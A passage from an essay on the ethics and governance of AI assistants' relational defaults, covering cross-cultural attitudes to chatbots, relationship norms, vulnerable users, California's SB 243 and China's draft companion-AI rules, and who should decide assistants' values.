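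The larger difficulty is that an opt-in mode leaves the default unchanged. Because people choose the mode, it mostly avoids the objection to imposing a view, but everyone else still gets the assistant that Anderson and colleagues criticise. Those who most need to hear an unwelcome opinion may be the least likely to ask for one. Making the mode the default would reach them, but the objection would then apply in full.

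### Attitudes in different countries

Both the minimal and the fuller theories have to work for people who disagree, and some of that disagreement is between cultures. Dunigan Folk and colleagues compared attitudes to chatbots across cultures in two studies published in 2025. In the first, of 675 university students, those with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those with a European background did. They were also less uncomfortable with the idea of someone else forming a social connection with one. The second, of 984 adults, found similar differences between people living in China and Japan and those living in the United States. The researchers linked these differences to a stronger tendency among the East Asian participants to see human qualities in technology.

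A default that treats companionship with a machine as second best will therefore seem more obvious in some countries than in others. But opinions of chatbots vary among both Americans and Japanese people, so a company that set its assistant's warmth by country would often misjudge individual users. The participants were also mostly reacting to imagined conversations, and they might think differently after a year of real ones.

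Laukkonen and colleagues cite surveys of flourishing in many countries that find recurring patterns, including the importance of social connection, alongside trade-offs that vary from place to place. These findings support a default that favours people's ties to each other, but they don't settle how to weigh those ties against privacy, duty or peace and quiet, or whether a machine can provide any of the connection.

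Designers who don't think about these differences are likely to reproduce one side of them. Laukkonen and colleagues also cite research showing that language models' default answers over-represent the opinions of Western, liberal and educated people. The training that turns a language model into an assistant can make this worse by reducing the variety of answers and moving them further from the spread of human opinion.

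Relationships with AI have no established customs yet. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes users who are unsure whether it is right to have a human partner and an AI partner at the same time, and what being faithful would mean. They also face stereotypes that their relationships are deviant or a substitute for real ones. An assistant that followed custom would therefore have none to follow here, and its replies might help create one.

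### Norms for different relationships

People also expect different things from different relationships within one culture. Reinecke, Earp and colleagues (2025) describe a model in which a relationship can serve four functions: care (helping somebody because they need it), transaction (keeping track of what each side gives and receives), hierarchy (one person having authority over the other) and mating (sex and romantic partnership). In earlier research, a representative sample of Americans rated how far each function belonged in relationships such as siblings, neighbours, or doctor and patient. They expected strong care between siblings, with little transaction or hierarchy and no mating. Between a boss and an employee, they expected less care and more transaction and hierarchy.

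These expectations predicted how another group of people judged particular acts. For example, people thought ignoring someone's emotional needs was worse between friends, and refusing a reasonable order was worse at work. The model predicted such judgements better than the two people's kinship, closeness or dependence on each other did. This is good evidence that moral judgements about relationships have a structure. But it comes from Americans judging relationships between humans, and Reinecke and colleagues only propose to test whether the finding carries over to AI. They doubt it will do so neatly, because an assistant presumably has no needs to care about and a company is involved in every transaction.

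An article in Stuff, a technology magazine, applies the idea to a chatbot that changes the subject when a user says he feels depressed. A friend who did this would be failing to care for him, but it might be acceptable from a tutor or a business's chatbot. A company could therefore choose defaults by role. Laukkonen and colleagues favour something similar, and would hold a tutoring assistant to the ethics of teaching and a mediating one to fairness and impartiality. The company would then not have to settle what the good life is, because people who disagree about that often agree about what a tutor should do.

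It works well for an assistant that has one job, but ChatGPT and Claude have more than one. Manzini and colleagues note that people switch roles without saying so, as when a young person learning to code starts telling the tutor about private troubles. The woman with the job application has done the same, and a brief acknowledgement that suits an editor would be cold from a friend. The norms of each role are fairly clear, but nobody has decided which role the assistant is in, and deciding whether it should be her friend raises the disputed question again.

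A role can also combine care with authority, as a therapist's does. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) raises the question of how such relationships should translate to AI. A coach mode has the same combination. We accept this combination from a therapist partly because she has trained, answers to a professional body and can lose her licence.

### When there is nobody safe to call

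A default that encourages human contact assumes that users have suitable people to turn to. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* points out that people who have social anxiety or a history of trauma, or who live far from anyone, may get emotional support from an AI companion that they couldn't get otherwise. Some may also use it to practise, and find human relationships easier later. For them, a companion might lead to the contact that the default is meant to encourage.

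Some people are at risk from those around them. Suppose a seventeen-year-old boy tells an assistant that he is gay and that his parents don't know. Suggesting that he talk to his family would be kind in many homes, but in others, following that advice could get him thrown out. The assistant can't tell which kind of home he lives in unless he says so. It also can't tell, unless told, that a woman's husband reads her messages or that a man's only friends are the people he drinks with.

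This objection is strong against naming particular people, but weaker against suggesting human contact in general. The assistant could ask, "Is there anyone you'd feel safe talking to about this?" The boy can then think of a teacher, or say no. That question assumes less than the one about his family, though it may be painful for someone who has no one to talk to. It also still implies that having someone would be good. Both the minimal and the fuller theories seem to accept this, and the assistant has no obvious way to say it neutrally.

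### Two laws

Legislators have started to write their own views into law. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that only do customer service, internal business tasks or technical assistance, game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could meet the definition, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion.

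The operator has to tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it is. The operator also has to publish its procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and self-harm. When it knows that a user is a minor, it has to remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. The right-hand column describes the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published in December 2025. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public in mainland China. Regulators often amend drafts, so the rules companies must now follow may differ.

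| | California's SB 243 | China's draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to take a break | Every three hours, for known minors | After two hours of continuous use, for everyone |
| Attachment among adults | No direct restriction | Replacing social interaction or inducing dependence may not be a design goal, and providers should act when a user seems dependent |
| Role of the family | None in using the chatbot | Guardians must consent before minors use emotional companions, and older users should name an emergency contact |
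| Imitating relatives | Not covered | Forbidden for older users |

California's law is close to the minimal theory. It covers deception, suicide and the protection of children, and contains almost nothing about how adults should live. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version of the bill that operators prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The law passes the test of justification fairly easily. Its effects are less even-handed, because it lets companies decide how to handle adults' attachment to chatbots, from which they may profit.

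The Chinese draft contains much more of a view. Under it, machines shouldn't set out to replace human company, for adults as well as children, and families have a part in supervising their members. An elderly widow couldn't use a service that imitated her late husband's voice, but their middle-aged daughter might be allowed to. Preventing fraud may be the reason for the difference, and that would be a neutral reason. The rules add to existing Chinese law, which Laukkonen and colleagues note already requires generative AI to conform to the core socialist values that the Communist Party has set.

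Neither law should be read as simply expressing its country's culture. In Folk and colleagues' research, people in China were more comfortable with social chatbots than Americans were, yet the Chinese regulator proposed the stricter rules. The regulator may have worried more because it expected people to like the product. Or it may care about things that a survey about enjoying a conversation doesn't measure, such as family life and social stability.

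### Who has standing to decide?

A company knows its product best and can correct a bad default within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But it has a stake in what the defaults are, and the few people who write the rules resemble each other. Laukkonen and colleagues call this a democratic deficit, in which a handful of scientists settle questions on which the public is divided.

Experts outside the companies don't agree either. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 workshop where they asked thirteen researchers from several fields which features of AI companions designers should turn off. The group identified few clear risks, mainly flattery and making the machine seem human. Even then, some wanted designers to curb these features, while others thought users should be free to choose an emotionally responsive system. Thirteen people at one event can't represent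 a field, but their disagreement suggests that expertise may not settle the matter.

Users have the best claim to decide matters that affect only themselves, such as how they spend their evenings. Their claim is weaker when a default affects somebody else, since a flatmate who receives a harsh message had no say in the assistant's settings. Manzini and colleagues' minimal theory allows for this, because under it a relationship with an assistant can be inappropriate because of its effects on others. Anderson and colleagues would also add limits on harm to people outside the conversation.

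Public consultation includes people who aren't using the assistant at the time. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, and Anthropic had a representative group of about 1,000 people draft principles for a model. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the model trained on those principles was less biased on several measures and did equally well on standard tests, so ordinary people can write usable rules. OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec in response to its survey, but turned down some proposals, including ones on erotica and tailored political content, because of the risks. It may have been right to do so, but the public has only an advisory role when the organiser can reject the results.

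Sample size limits how accurately such a group can represent people in unusual circumstances. With 1,000 people, an estimate of majority opinion is accurate to within about three percentage points. If 2% of the population is housebound, the sample will contain about 20 housebound people, and an estimate of their opinion could be off by more than 20 points. Organisers can recruit more of them, but they first have to decide that being housebound is one of the characteristics that matter for the question. Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle whether the majority's view of friendship should determine how an assistant responds to a housebound woman.

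Laukkonen and colleagues add that such consultations have mostly covered risks, and should include direct questions about which capacities an assistant ought to cultivate and which ideas of well-being it should draw on. These questions would make the consultations more relevant to defaults about relationships, but would probably also produce less agreement.

Legislatures have the clearest authority. Voters can remove their members, and a law binds every company, so no firm loses customers by being the only one to comply. But legislatures act slowly, while the technology changes every few months, and their laws apply only within their own borders. The state also enforces laws, so arguments for neutrality based on coercion apply to any default a legislature imposes. If governments ought not to favour one idea of the good life, they have less freedom than OpenAI to make assistants encourage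 friendship.

Who should decide therefore depends on the decision. Legislators are well placed to forbid deception and threats, which nearly everyone condemns and some companies may find profitable, but not to decide whether an assistant should ask about a sister. Users can decide that for themselves once they have noticed the default, and the company that sets the default could at least publish its reasons and consult the people it will affect.

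### Several assistants or one

If no single view suits everyone, perhaps there shouldn't be a single default. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or worse, because knowledge of what is good for people is local and scattered. They would prefer many centers of authority, with a company supplying a capable but adaptable model and communities, charities or professional bodies each adding their own layer of values. A parent might buy a home-schooling package from an educational charity, or an online forum might set the manner of its members' assistants. Groups could copy a set of values, change it, and leave.

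They also describe three ways for AI to reflect disagreement, which Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024. An assistant can present the whole range of reasonable answers, let people choose a perspective, or give each answer as often as the population would. Presenting the range suits an essay question better than a passing remark about a sister. Matching the population would be odd because chance, rather than anything about the woman, would determine the reply. If half the public thought the assistant should ask about the sister and a quarter thought it should simply be warm, she would get a question half the time and warmth a quarter of the time. Letting people choose a perspective is the most promising of the three for personal relations, and comes closest to having several assistants.

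Variety also helps even if people choose badly. If everybody uses the same default and it turns out to make people lonelier, the mistake affects everybody and researchers have nothing to compare it with. With several assistants that have different defaults, each mistake affects fewer people and researchers are more likely to notice it.

Whether variety gives people a default they agree with is less certain. Suppose that 50% of users hold one view of good relationships, 30% another and 20% a third. One default that follows the majority suits half of them. With three assistants, one for each view, everyone who chooses carefully gets a match. Those who don't choose, and end up with any of the three by chance, match a third of the time. If a share c of users chooses carefully, the share who get an assistant that suits them is

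c + (1 − c)/3

This is above 50% only if c is more than a quarter. If just 10% of users choose carefully, three assistants suit 40% of users, fewer than the single default did. If those who don't choose all start with the majority's assistant, the share rises to c + (1 − c)/2, which is never below half. But that assistant would be a shared default for most people, and someone would have to decide what it does.

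People also choose an assistant for many reasons. A programmer may pick the one that writes the best code and also talk to it when he is lonely, though he didn't choose it for its manner. Separating the values from the underlying model would help, because he could change the assistant's manner without losing its coding ability. It wouldn't help with values that the basic training has already put in, and only a few companies can afford to do that training. Competition between these separate sets of values might also favour the ones that make people most attached to their assistants.

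People within a community also disagree. A religious congregation might adopt an assistant that encourages wives to defer to their husbands, and many members might welcome it. A wife who didn't would have less choice than with a general assistant, since her husband or pastor may have picked this one. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on people's freedom to leave, but to do so she would need her own account, a way to use it privately, and some knowledge that other assistants would answer her differently.
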